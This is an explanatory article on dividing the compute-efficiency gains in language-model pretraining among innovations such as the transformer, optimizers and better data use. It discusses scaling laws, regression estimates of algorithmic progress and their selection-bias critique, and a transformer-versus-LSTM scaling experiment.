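# How much of the efficiency gain in training language models came from each innovation

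## What a compute saving is and how it can be divided

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During a stage of training called pretraining, developers run the program on a huge amount of text and adjust the parameters when its predictions are wrong.

Pretraining a model to a given quality takes far less computation today than it did in 2012. Researchers have found better architectures (the layout of the calculations inside a model), most importantly the transformer of 2017, and better optimizers (the procedures that adjust the model's parameters). They have also found a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it is trained on, developed mixture-of-experts designs that send each piece of text through only part of the model, and made many smaller changes. *Algorithmic Progress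 in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that these innovations together reduced the computation needed roughly 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. Working out which innovations produced the saving, or whether gains of that size can come again, requires a unit for measuring the saving and a rule for dividing it.

Compute savings are measured here in arithmetic operations. A faster chip performs the same number of operations in less time, so it does not count as a saving. FlashAttention speeds up part of the transformer by moving data more efficiently. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the advances that cut training time and energy without changing the number of operations. The measure also excludes improvements made after pretraining, such as teaching a finished model to use a web browser.

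### Loss, FLOP and scaling laws

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At every position it assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually followed, averaged over a long stretch of text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) uses this measure, in nats. A lower loss is better: at a loss of 3 the model typically assigned about 5% to the right token, and at a loss of 2 about 14%.

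The loss never reaches zero because text is partly unpredictable. For example, the opening of a news story doesn't determine the surname of the next witness. The part of the loss that no model can remove is called the irreducible loss, and better training can reduce only the rest. The irreducible loss depends on the text, so it differs between datasets. Gundlach and colleagues use 1.9 for C4, a sample of web pages, and cite other researchers' fits that range from 1.68 to 2.01. A loss on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to the loss on another, and losses also aren't comparable when the text is split into tokens differently.

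Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning single additions and multiplications, in a training run. Kaplan and colleagues give a rule of thumb for it. To process one token, a model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations. The calculation then runs backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or another 4 per parameter. Training compute is therefore about 6 × parameters × tokens, or C ≈ 6ND. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, has 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The rule leaves out some operations whose number depends on the length of the passage the model reads at once. These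 were a small share of the total in the models that Kaplan and colleagues mainly studied.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives the loss from the size of the training run. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and fitted this one:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the penalty for having only N parameters, and the third is the penalty for having trained on only D tokens. Since compute is about 6ND, a fixed budget forces a trade between the two: a bigger model must read less. If the developer picks the best split at every budget, the formula reduces to one in compute alone:

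L = E + K/C^γ

The scaling exponent γ determines how fast loss falls toward the floor as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues measured it at 0.093 for a modern transformer. This value implies that ten times the compute removes about 19% of the reducible loss (everything above the floor), and that halving the reducible loss takes about 1,700 times the compute.

On a curve this flat, a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute. At the same exponent, a method that lowers the reducible loss by 5% has the same effect as using 1.7 times as much compute (arithmetic). *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) converts loss to compute in this way for a harmful change, the repetition of text within the training data. In the worst case, a model of 344 million parameters ended at a loss that a run without repeats would have reached with about 67% of the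 compute. About a third of the compute was therefore wasted, and the difference in loss alone would have made the waste look much smaller.

### Compute-equivalent gain

The standard name for a saving expressed this way is compute-equivalent gain. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term to compare improvements that different researchers had measured on different tests. The same procedure works for pretraining. Suppose the old method reaches a loss of 3.0 with 10²⁰ FLOP, and the new method reaches 2.9 with the same compute. If the old method would need 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach 2.9, the gain is 3x.

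The same compute saving can be reported as two different percentages, and both are in use. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) describes a multiplier of 1.4 as a 40% saving, because the old optimizer needs 40% more compute than the new one. But the new optimizer needs only 1/1.4, or about 71%, of the compute the old one needs, so switching reduces compute by about 29%.

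A gain is also meaningful only relative to a reference algorithm, the older method it is compared with, and its size depends on how well that method was run. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier of 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. If AlexNet's creators had stopped training after 62 passes over their data, the same calculation would have given a 30-fold fall, with no change in the newer systems. Davidson and colleagues therefore require that both methods make the best use of their compute, which is hard to guarantee for an architecture that few people still tune.

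### When the gain depends on the budget

A single multiplier is enough only if the gain is the same at every budget. Gundlach and colleagues drop that assumption and define the gain as a function, f(C), where the new method needs compute C/f(C) to match the loss the old method reaches with compute C. A change is scale-invariant if f is constant and scale-dependent if f varies. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that one experiment at one size would be enough to measure the value of a change known to be scale-invariant, while a scale-dependent change needs experiments at many sizes.

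Recent papers include examples of both treatments. *Puro-2B* (2026) compares two optimizers on five models of 0.17 to 1.7 billion parameters and fits a single gain of 1.19x to all of them. Because the fit assumes a constant gain, it isn't evidence that the gain is constant. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, tested a transformer that gains layers partway through training. Its advantage over a standard transformer was 1.55x at 10²⁰ FLOP and 1.8x at 1.2 × 10²¹, and their fitted curves project 2.7x at 10²⁵. In contrast, Ferbach and colleagues found in their experiments that the advantage of several optimizers over AdamW, the usual one, shrank as the models grew.

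To see how a varying gain affects the accounting, suppose a new method has a gain of 4x when the old method uses 10²⁰ FLOP, and the gain doubles with every hundredfold increase in the old method's compute, reaching 8x at 10²² FLOP. The new method then needs 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to match the old one at 10²⁰ FLOP.

That calculation holds the old method's compute fixed. One could equally fix the new method's compute at 10²⁰ FLOP, in which case the old method would need about 5.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach the same loss, a gain of 5.1x. This gain is larger because the new method reaches a lower loss with 10²⁰ FLOP than with a quarter of it, and the old method's disadvantage grows as the target loss falls.

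| Budget | Gain when the old method has this budget | Gain when the new method has this budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 4x | 5.1x |
| 10²² FLOP | 8x | 11.6x |

All four numbers correctly describe the same two methods. Gundlach and colleagues hold the old method's compute fixed, as do Chen and colleagues when they state a gain at a given budget. Davidson and colleagues hold the new method's compute fixed. The two conventions give the same gain for a scale-invariant change, which is probably why few people worry about the choice. But two careful papers could report rather different gains from identical data if the change depends strongly on scale.

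Scaling laws show how a gain can grow with compute. If two methods have the same irreducible loss and the same exponent but different constants K, one curve is a shifted copy of the other and the gain is the same at every scale. If the exponents differ, the gain grows or shrinks as a power of compute. The invented pair would need only a modest difference, for instance 0.079 for the old method and 0.093 for the new (arithmetic). Chen and colleagues note that improvements to the constant are more common. A gain can also grow with compute when a developer corrects a bad division of the budget between model size and data, because the inefficiency from a bad division can increase with the budget.

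Because the gain depends on scale, it can also rise without any new invention. Suppose every laboratory adopts the new method when budgets are 10²⁰ FLOP, and budgets then grow a hundredfold. The gain over the old method, with the old method's compute set equal to the budget, rises from 4x to 8x, but there is no gain over the method already in use. Extrapolating the rise from 4x to 8x predicts progress that depends entirely on someone continuing to pay for larger runs.

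### Turning multipliers into shares

Compute savings multiply when changes are combined. If one change halves the compute and another cuts what remains by a factor of four, the total saving is 8x, and it makes little sense to ask what fraction of the eight belongs to each. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, which can be divided. The first change doubles efficiency once and the second doubles it twice, so their shares of the total on a log scale are one third and two thirds.

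Ho and colleagues calculate the transformer's share of the total gain on a log scale. Their central estimate is a gain of about 7x from the transformer, out of a total of about 20,000x. A 7x gain is 2.8 doublings and a 20,000x gain is 14.3, so the transformer's log share is about 20%. Dividing 7 by 20,000 directly would give a share of 0.035%, which makes little sense for a change that cut the compute needed by six sevenths.

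Log shares add up to 100% only if the separate multipliers multiply to the total. They may not, because innovations can overlap, so that two together save less than the product of their separate gains. The shares also change with the compute budget if any of the innovations is scale-dependent. Suppose the scale-dependent change in the invented pair is combined with a scale-invariant change worth 4x. At 10²⁰ FLOP, each saves 4x and accounts for half of the 16x total. At 10²² FLOP, the scale-dependent change saves 8x and accounts for 60% of the 32x total. A claim about an innovation's share of the saving is therefore incomplete without the compute budget and the reference algorithm.

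### Ways of attributing the gains

Researchers have four main ways of getting the multipliers in the first place.

Regression on published results fits a statistical model to the reported performance of many systems to estimate how much less compute later ones needed. Ho and colleagues did this with about 231 language models, and *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) uses regression to separate scaling, progress that all firms share, and advantages particular to one firm. An ablation removes or reverts one component of a working system and measures the extra compute needed to reach the same loss, as Gundlach and colleagues did with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters. A scaling experiment trains models at a series of sizes with each of two methods and fits a scaling law to each method's results, which gives the gain as a function of compute. A comparison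 of whole recipes trains a complete old system and a complete new one to the same performance, as Hernandez and Brown did with image classifiers.

These methods have different weaknesses. Regression can cover a decade of history with few resources, but Ho and colleagues warn that theirs cannot reliably attribute gains to specific innovations, and that algorithms and compute budgets grew together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Ablations can measure the gain from a specific component, but only at model sizes the experimenter has the resources to train. If the gain grows with compute, a small ablation will understate the gain in a large training run. Scaling experiments measure how the gain changes with compute, but the largest transformers in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments had about 29 million parameters, and their reconstruction of the total gain extends the fitted curves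 to 2023 compute budgets, far beyond anything they trained. Comparing whole recipes avoids the problem of overlapping components, but it gives only a combined gain for all of them.

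## How large the total saving is

The 22,000-fold saving is an extrapolation, and nobody has observed a saving that large. Ho and colleagues estimated a yearly rate of improvement by fitting a formula to the published results of language models from 2012 to 2023, then extended that rate over nine years. They call the extrapolation naive, and they found no gain of even 10,000x anywhere in their data. How far to trust the total therefore depends on how they estimated the rate.

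### From published results to a halving time

Their dataset began with over 400 models. They took most of these from about 200 papers and evaluated 25 themselves. Every model had a score on WikiText-103, WikiText-2 (both made of Wikipedia articles) or Penn Treebank, which are long-standing text benchmarks. About 231 models had every input to the formula: publication date, number of parameters, number of training tokens, and perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss.

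The simplest way to use such data would be to pick one level of performance and compare how much compute successive models needed to reach it. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) showed that the result depends heavily on the level chosen. Early models can reach an easy target with modestly more compute, which makes new methods look less valuable, but they might need almost any amount of compute to reach a hard one. The pace that Hernandez and Brown measured for image classifiers could vary about tenfold depending on the target. Erdil and Besiroglu instead fitted one formula to models at all levels of performance, and Ho and colleagues adapted their approach to language models.

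They start from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and replace N and D with "effective" parameters and data, which grow with the calendar year Y:

N_eff = N × e^(g_N(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(g_D(Y − Y₀))

L = E + A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

Y₀ is a reference year, and g_N and g_D are yearly growth rates. If g_D were 0.7, a token in one year would be worth about two tokens from the year before. A model from 2020 therefore has a lower predicted loss than a model from 2015 with the same N and D, and the difference counts as algorithmic progress.

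The fit produces β, which determines how fast the data penalty shrinks as D grows, and the yearly rate at which the penalty shrinks when D stays the same. Dividing that yearly rate by β gives g_D. This converts a year of improvement into the extra data that would have had the same effect. The same calculation gives g_N. Since compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows at the rate g_N + g_D, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/(g_N + g_D) years.

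In the fitted values from the paper's first version (March 2024), the data penalty shrank by 0.036 a year and β was 0.040, so g_D was 0.90. The parameter penalty shrank by 0.004 a year and α was 0.068, so g_N was 0.06. Adding the two rates gives 0.96 a year, which implies that the compute needed halves every 8.7 months, close to the paper's own median of 8.4.

In this example, nearly all of the estimated progress comes from better use of data, but the estimate is weak evidence about the actual source. Neither yearly rate was statistically significant on its own. When the dataset was resampled, a higher value for one rate tended to come with a lower value for the other, so only their sum was reasonably stable.

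### From a halving time to 22,000x

In the final version, published at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, the preferred formula now gives a halving time of 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months. Ho and colleagues also tried many alternative formulas. Pooling their results gives a median of 7.5 months, which the abstract rounds to ["about 8 months"]. The pooled interval is 1.7 to 22.5 months, much wider than the 5 to 14 months in the March version.

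Small differences in the halving time become large ones over nine years:

| Compute needed halves every | Origin of the figure | Total saving, 2014 to 2023 (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 months | Fast end of the pooled interval | about 10¹⁹x |
| 6.1 months | Preferred formula | about 210,000x |
| 7.5 months | Median of the pooled formulas | about 22,000x |
| 8 months | Rounded headline figure | about 11,600x |
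| 22.5 months | Slow end of the pooled interval | about 28x |

The top row is not credible, and Ho and colleagues say they are sceptical of the fastest rates. The remaining rows still span a factor of several thousand. The 22,000x estimate is the middle of a very wide distribution, and just rounding 7.5 months up to 8 nearly halves it.

Ho and colleagues also checked the rate of progress more directly by looking for later models that matched an earlier model's perplexity with less compute. The final version reports halving times of 11.7 months at the level of Megatron-LM, a large transformer from 2019, and 16.6 months at the level of ALiBi, a later system. This works out to a saving of only about 600x or 90x over nine years. The March version also used other reference models, including GPT-2 and Gopher, which gave halving times of 6 and 7 months. The check compares too few models to establish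 the rate of progress, but it makes very slow progress look unlikely.

The saving also includes gains from changes that aren't algorithms in the ordinary sense. Models trained on cleaner text would need fewer tokens, and the formula doesn't separate this from a better way of learning from the same text. Newer models also read longer passages at once, which makes the next token easier to predict. Ho and colleagues roughly estimated that the yearly reduction in loss from longer passages could have been 10 to 60% of the reduction from all measured algorithmic progress.

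### Scale and algorithms

The physical compute used in training grew even faster than efficiency. Ho and colleagues estimate that it has grown roughly a millionfold since 2014. Multiplying this by the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency gives a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute. Physical compute accounts for about 58% of that increase on a log scale (calculated from these figures).

They also estimated how much each source contributed to the improvement in perplexity. The effects interact, because better algorithms reduce perplexity by less if a larger training run has already reduced it. They therefore used Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added.

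Suppose perplexity falls from 100 to 40. Scale alone would have brought it to 50, and algorithms alone to 70. If we count scale first, it contributes 50 points and algorithms contribute the remaining 10. If we count algorithms first, each contributes 30. Averaging the two orders gives scale 40 points and algorithms 20, so scale gets two thirds of the credit.

Ho and colleagues compared pairs of models to estimate how much of the improvement came from scale, meaning more parameters and more data, and how much came from algorithms. Between a recurrent network of 2012 and GPT-3, about three quarters came from scale and 24% from algorithms. Algorithms contributed only 5% between an early transformer of 2018 and GPT-2, a much larger model released a year later. They contributed 44% between the 2012 network and a 2016 LSTM (long short-term memory network, the leading architecture before the transformer).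 Ho and colleagues summarize that scale accounts for 60 to 95% of performance gains and algorithms for 5 to 40%, although the 44% falls slightly outside that range. They describe the values for individual pairs as illustrative.

This split treats algorithmic progress as a single quantity, so a 24% share could come from one invention or from a hundred that contributed equally. The share also depends on spending. If budgets had stayed at their 2014 level, the same inventions would have accounted for all of the improvement that occurred. Tamay Besiroglu, one of the lead authors, told MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, that he thinks algorithms improved at a roughly constant rate and that their share fell because compute grew so much.

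### Laboratories choose their budgets

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the formula for converting a year of improvement into an equivalent amount of data wrongly assumes that every laboratory has the same algorithms in a given year. Some laboratories are ahead of others, and they decide how much to spend after learning, perhaps from small experiments, how good their methods are.

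If the laboratories with the best methods also train on the most data, their models have a low loss for both reasons. The formula has no variable for a laboratory's methods, so the fit then attributes both effects to data, and the fitted β is too high. As a result, a year of improvement looks equivalent to less extra data than it really was, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low.

The bias is reversed if better methods go with smaller training runs. A laboratory that can beat its rivals with a modest amount of data has less reason to use more. Data then looks less useful than it is, so the estimate of β is too low and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too high. Whitfill finds both directions of bias plausible. In a simulation with true progress of 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between the quality of methods and the amount of data produced an estimate of 16.5%, while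 a correlation of −0.5 produced 93%. He warns against taking the exact sizes of these biases seriously.

Whitfill argues that Ho and colleagues overestimate the rate of progress by comparing their β with one from controlled experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues kept the method fixed while they varied the amount of data, so laboratories' choices couldn't bias their result. They found a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' value is about 0.04. Since the rate of progress is a yearly improvement divided by β, Whitfill estimates, as a first pass, that Ho and colleagues overstate the rate about ninefold.

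If the estimated rate were nine times too high, the halving time would rise from 7.5 months to more than five and a half years, and the saving between 2014 and 2023 would fall from 22,000x to about 3x. A correction that large is hard to reconcile with the matched models described above, whose halving times of 6 to 17 months don't depend on β, although those comparisons use few models and have selection problems of their own.

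Ho and colleagues had offered another possible explanation for the low β in March 2024, before Whitfill wrote. Their value agrees well with the older scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues. About 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, a range in which the two laws predict similar slopes, so the data may not be enough to distinguish the exponents. Ho and colleagues had also set the irreducible loss to zero, which could in principle distort β, but adding it back gave similar exponents. Whitfill himself says the two values could differ for many reasons besides selection.

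Anson Ho, the first author, has since called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's review *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, and several of the 2024 paper's authors worked there.) He also reports that Whitfill found a bug in the paper's code, which had little effect on the numbers. He still thinks that the compute needed for a given capability falls several times a year, because different methods keep giving similar rates.

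### Estimates from newer models

One way to avoid the selection problem is to measure the value of extra compute among models that share a training recipe. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using a different measure of performance. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability number for each model. This lets researchers compare models that never took the same test and follow progress after older tests become too easy.

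They then assumed that capability equals k times the logarithm of training compute, plus a term b for the quality of the algorithms. They compared models of different sizes within three Meta families (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1) and found an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x a year.

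However, the estimate varies by model family, from 5x a year for LLaMA to 4x for LLaMA 2 and 20x for LLaMA 3.1. With statistical error, the range is 1x to 50x. Only twelve models, four from each family, determine k. Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it. They also assume that gains are the same at every scale, because they lacked the data to test this.

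The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, gives a much higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some earlier model already has. MIRI drew a line through the most compute-efficient models of 2023 to 2025 and estimated a rate of 16x to 60x a year, including improvements made after pretraining.

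Such lines are often based on only a few models. Ho gives an extreme example in the Epoch review. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, the gain would be a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million.

Catch-up rates can also rise because of distillation, in which a small model is trained on the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute, but that 3% doesn't include the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation can therefore greatly reduce the compute needed to match an existing model without reducing the compute needed to build a better one.

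| Estimate | What stays fixed | Yearly fall in the compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on standard texts | about 3x |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined benchmark capability | 6x (1x to 50x) |
| MIRI | Capability that earlier models had reached | 16x to 60x |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | Capability, with post-training included | 10x (2x to 50x) |

The first row measures only text prediction, while the others include skills that developers teach after pretraining, so the rise from 3x to 60x doesn't show that progress accelerated. Benchmarks are also easier to train for than text prediction, so part of the newer gains may not carry over to other tasks.

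Close agreement between estimates is not necessarily reassuring. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three that correspond to halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. The first is the 2024 regression, the second is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third comes from the falling prices of open models. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year, but prices reflect the cost of chips and of running a finished model as well as the efficiency of training.

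Ho doubts that algorithms alone could explain his best guess of 10x a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet their designs aren't very different. He suggests that much of the gain came from better training data, and much of the rest from a few innovations whose value grows with compute. For the second explanation he relies on Gundlach and colleagues, and quotes a gain of 2.23x a year from their work. That figure matches their earlier total of 6,930x over eleven years. Their current total of 3,360x works out to about 2.1x a year.

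### What a trend over time cannot separate

The 2024 formula uses only the date to account for everything that improved between 2012 and 2023, so the fitted rate would be the same whether one invention produced half of the gain or forty inventions contributed equally. Even the timing of a large invention is hard to detect. Ho and colleagues let the rate change at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 and found a pronounced difference only for 2017. They describe the test as too weak to rule out smaller changes.

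They estimated the transformer's contribution separately by adding a term for it, which was possible because their data included 103 transformers and 127 other models. If nearly every laboratory adopts a new optimizer at about the same time, there are too few comparable models without it to separate its effect from the general trend.

Gundlach and colleagues note that the compute used for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, the scale-dependent gain in the previous section's invented example would rise by about 24% a year (calculated here). A regression on time would record this rise as steady progress, even though larger compute budgets caused it.

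Ho and colleagues tested formulas in which the scaling exponents change over time, which would allow for gains of this kind. These formulas predicted the results of models left out of the fit almost as well as their preferred formula. The published record is therefore consistent with either a steady stream of inventions or a few old ones whose value kept growing. Telling these two explanations apart requires scaling experiments.

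## The transformer

The transformer replaced the LSTM as the standard architecture for language models after 2017. Of the innovations since 2012, it is the most likely to have kept growing in value after its invention. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training both architectures at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with compute in their experiments, and they estimate it reached several hundredfold at 2023 compute budgets. However, the estimate depends heavily on how well they trained the LSTM.

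### How each architecture uses earlier text

An LSTM processes text one token at a time. Between tokens it keeps a list of numbers called the cell state. The developer fixes the length of this list in advance, so the network has the same amount of room for a thousand tokens of earlier text as for ten.

Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, break each step into three gates and a cell update. The network computes all four from the new token and its own output at the previous token. Each gate is a list of numbers between 0 and 1. The forget gate f determines how much of the old state survives. The cell update g contains new information, and the input gate i determines how much of it enters the state. The output gate o determines how much of the new state the network passes on:

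new state = f × old state + i × g

output = o × tanh(new state)

The function tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1.

Suppose a news story names a witness and mentions her again 500 tokens later. The LSTM can use the first mention to predict the second only if its internal state still holds the relevant information after 500 updates. During training, the correction for a wrong prediction must also pass back through those 500 steps, and it can shrink along the way.

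A transformer keeps a separate list of numbers for every position in the text. A mechanism called attention lets each position draw on the earlier ones directly. For every position, the model computes a query q, a key k and a value v, which are also lists of numbers. To update one position, it multiplies that position's query with the key of each position up to and including its own, which gives one matching score per position. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and averages the values using those weights:

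weight of position j = e^(q·k_j/√d) / (sum of the same expression over all positions read)

output = sum of (weight of position j × v_j)

Here d is the length of a key. The model can now reach the witness's name in one step, whether it appeared 5 or 500 tokens earlier. After attention, a small feed-forward network processes each position separately. The transformer repeats both operations in every layer.

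Direct access to earlier tokens takes more computation as the text gets longer, because the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. Droppo and Elibol count about 12u² multiplications per token for a transformer layer of width u, plus 2u for each position in the context. An LSTM layer of the same width needs about 8u², however long the text is. The comparisons account for most of the transformer layer's multiplications only when the context is longer than 6u positions, which is about 1,500 tokens at a width of 256.

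### Fewer operations and faster training

The transformer may reach a lower loss than an LSTM trained with the same number of operations. It also lets a chip carry out those operations faster.

Transformers train faster than recurrent networks, such as LSTMs, because they can process all the tokens in a text at the same time (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025, *Rethinking LLM Advancement*). The whole text is already available during training, but a recurrent network still needs the state at one token before it can compute the state at the next, so a text of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 consecutive steps. Processing tokens in parallel suits modern chips, which perform thousands of multiplications at once.

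FLOP counts don't measure this advantage, just as they don't measure the benefit of a faster chip. The gains in this section therefore explain only part of the reason laboratories switched.

Faster training may also have helped compute budgets grow. Ho and colleagues note that their estimate could understate the transformer's importance if the architecture made it easier to use large amounts of compute. In that case, some of the improvement they attribute to scale would also have depended on the transformer.

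### The scaling experiment

Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with about 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters on C4. All the models used sequences of 128 tokens and were trained on 40 tokens per parameter. The larger LSTMs were wider but still had one layer, while the larger transformers were both wider and deeper.

There were two kinds of transformer, a modern one with improvements from after 2017 and an early-style one with four components returned to roughly their 2017 form. Comparing the LSTM with the early-style version keeps later improvements from inflating the gain attributed to the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

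The learning rate, which determines how far the parameters move at each update, can greatly affect the final loss. Gundlach and colleagues tuned it separately for each architecture. They tried eight learning rates at each of eleven model widths, in short runs that used 5% of the token budget from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law. They then fitted a trend relating the best learning rate to model size and used it to set the rate for the full runs.

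For each amount of compute from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards, they took the lowest loss that any model of a given architecture had reached. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the rest:

| Architecture | Scaling exponent | Coefficient K |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |
| Early-style transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |

Increasing compute tenfold removes about 14% of the LSTM's reducible loss and 19% of the modern transformer's, as calculated from their scaling exponents. Most of the difference in exponents already exists between the LSTM and the early-style transformer, so the later improvements can account for only the rest.

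The modern transformer needs 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach a loss of 4.4. Both figures come from the fitted curves. Individual training runs give a gain of 5.9 times at a loss of 5.3.

The 29x gain probably involves some extrapolation. By the rule C ≈ 6ND, the largest LSTM run used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, but the fitted curve doesn't reach a loss of 4.4 until about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP (own calculation). The two numbers are therefore weaker evidence than they appear that the gain grew within the range of the experiment.

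### Extending the curves to 2023

The gain at any budget follows from setting the two fitted losses equal. For the early-style transformer and the LSTM, the irreducible loss cancels:

74.9 / C_T^0.089 = 39.7 / C_L^0.067

Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction uses a compute budget of roughly 1.3 × 10²² FLOP for 2023. At that budget, an early-style transformer would have a reducible loss of 74.9 / (1.3 × 10²²)^0.089, or about 0.81. To match it, an LSTM would need (39.7/0.81)^(1/0.067), or about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is about 1,400 times as much compute.

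One could instead give the LSTM the 2023 budget. Its reducible loss would be about 1.31, which the transformer would reach with 5.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. This gives a gain of only about 230x from the same two curves:

| Which model has 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Loss to match | Compute the other model needs | Gain (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-style transformer | 2.71 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | about 1,400x |
| LSTM | 3.21 | 5.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | about 230x |

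Gundlach and colleagues' formal definition keeps the older method's compute fixed, which corresponds to the second row. Their published figure of 1,309x is much closer to the first row. It estimates how much compute an LSTM would have needed to match a 2023 transformer. That is a reasonable thing to estimate, but applying the formal definition would give a number about six times smaller.

They then reduce the 1,309x to 352x because many early transformers followed Kaplan and colleagues' advice on model size, which left too little of the budget for training data. With the same adjustment, they estimate a gain of about 77x at 2017 budgets. The rise from 77x to 352x comes from larger budgets, since the calculation compares the same two architectures in both years. When the transformer's compute is fixed, its unadjusted gain roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in budget (arithmetic).

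### How much the extrapolation can bear

The largest transformer run used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the same 6ND rule. The 2023 budget is nearly five orders of magnitude larger than that, and six larger than the start of the fitted range. The LSTM's curve must be extrapolated even further, because matching the 2023 transformer would take 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about eight orders of magnitude more than the largest LSTM run.

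A small error in an exponent becomes a large error in the estimated saving when extrapolated this far. Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the modern transformer's exponent and the LSTM's by 25% in each direction, or only about 0.0065, while keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. Their estimate of the total saving from all innovations, normally 3,360x, then ranged from 485x to 35,860x.

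They also varied the exponent while keeping the coefficient fixed, and the total ranged from 17x to 2.16 million x. That test is too harsh, because it changes the predicted loss even at compute budgets where they trained models. A fairer test keeps the predicted loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, and the highest total is still more than 70 times the lowest.

The statistical error of 0.001 in the LSTM's exponent understates the uncertainty, because it measures only how closely the points follow a line, and a badly tuned LSTM can follow a line very closely. Gundlach and colleagues expect tuning, the choice of irreducible loss and the dataset to matter more than the fit.

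### Whether the LSTM had a fair chance

The transformer results have some outside support. Gundlach and colleagues compare their exponent with the values of 0.092 to 0.106 that Porian and colleagues found for transformers with the same tokenizer and slightly different data. Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on how LSTMs scale. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers well, but nobody has made a similar effort for LSTMs.

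Many of the LSTM's settings came from a 2017 study by Melis and colleagues, who worked with much smaller datasets. One was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to stop it from memorizing a small dataset. With much more text, dropout did more harm than good, and removing it lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9.

Calculated from the LSTM's scaling exponent, that improvement is equivalent to about eight times the compute. The transformer's whole measured advantage at a loss of 5.3 is roughly as large. Gundlach and colleagues fixed this problem, but there could be others. They acknowledge that extensive tuning at every size might improve the LSTM's scaling.

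The LSTM was also at a disadvantage in learning from distant text because, to save memory and time, its training passed corrections back through only 32 tokens, although the sequences were 128 tokens long. The transformer could learn from connections across the whole sequence. If the LSTM's training had passed corrections back through the full sequence, it might have learned to keep useful information for longer.

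A further problem is that the models divided their parameters differently. The tokenizer has 50,257 tokens, and each model needs a table with one row for every token. In the largest LSTM, this table contains about 19.3 million of the 20.5 million parameters (calculated). The recurrent layer, the only part that carries information through the text, has about 1.2 million. In the largest transformer, the table contains less than half of the parameters.

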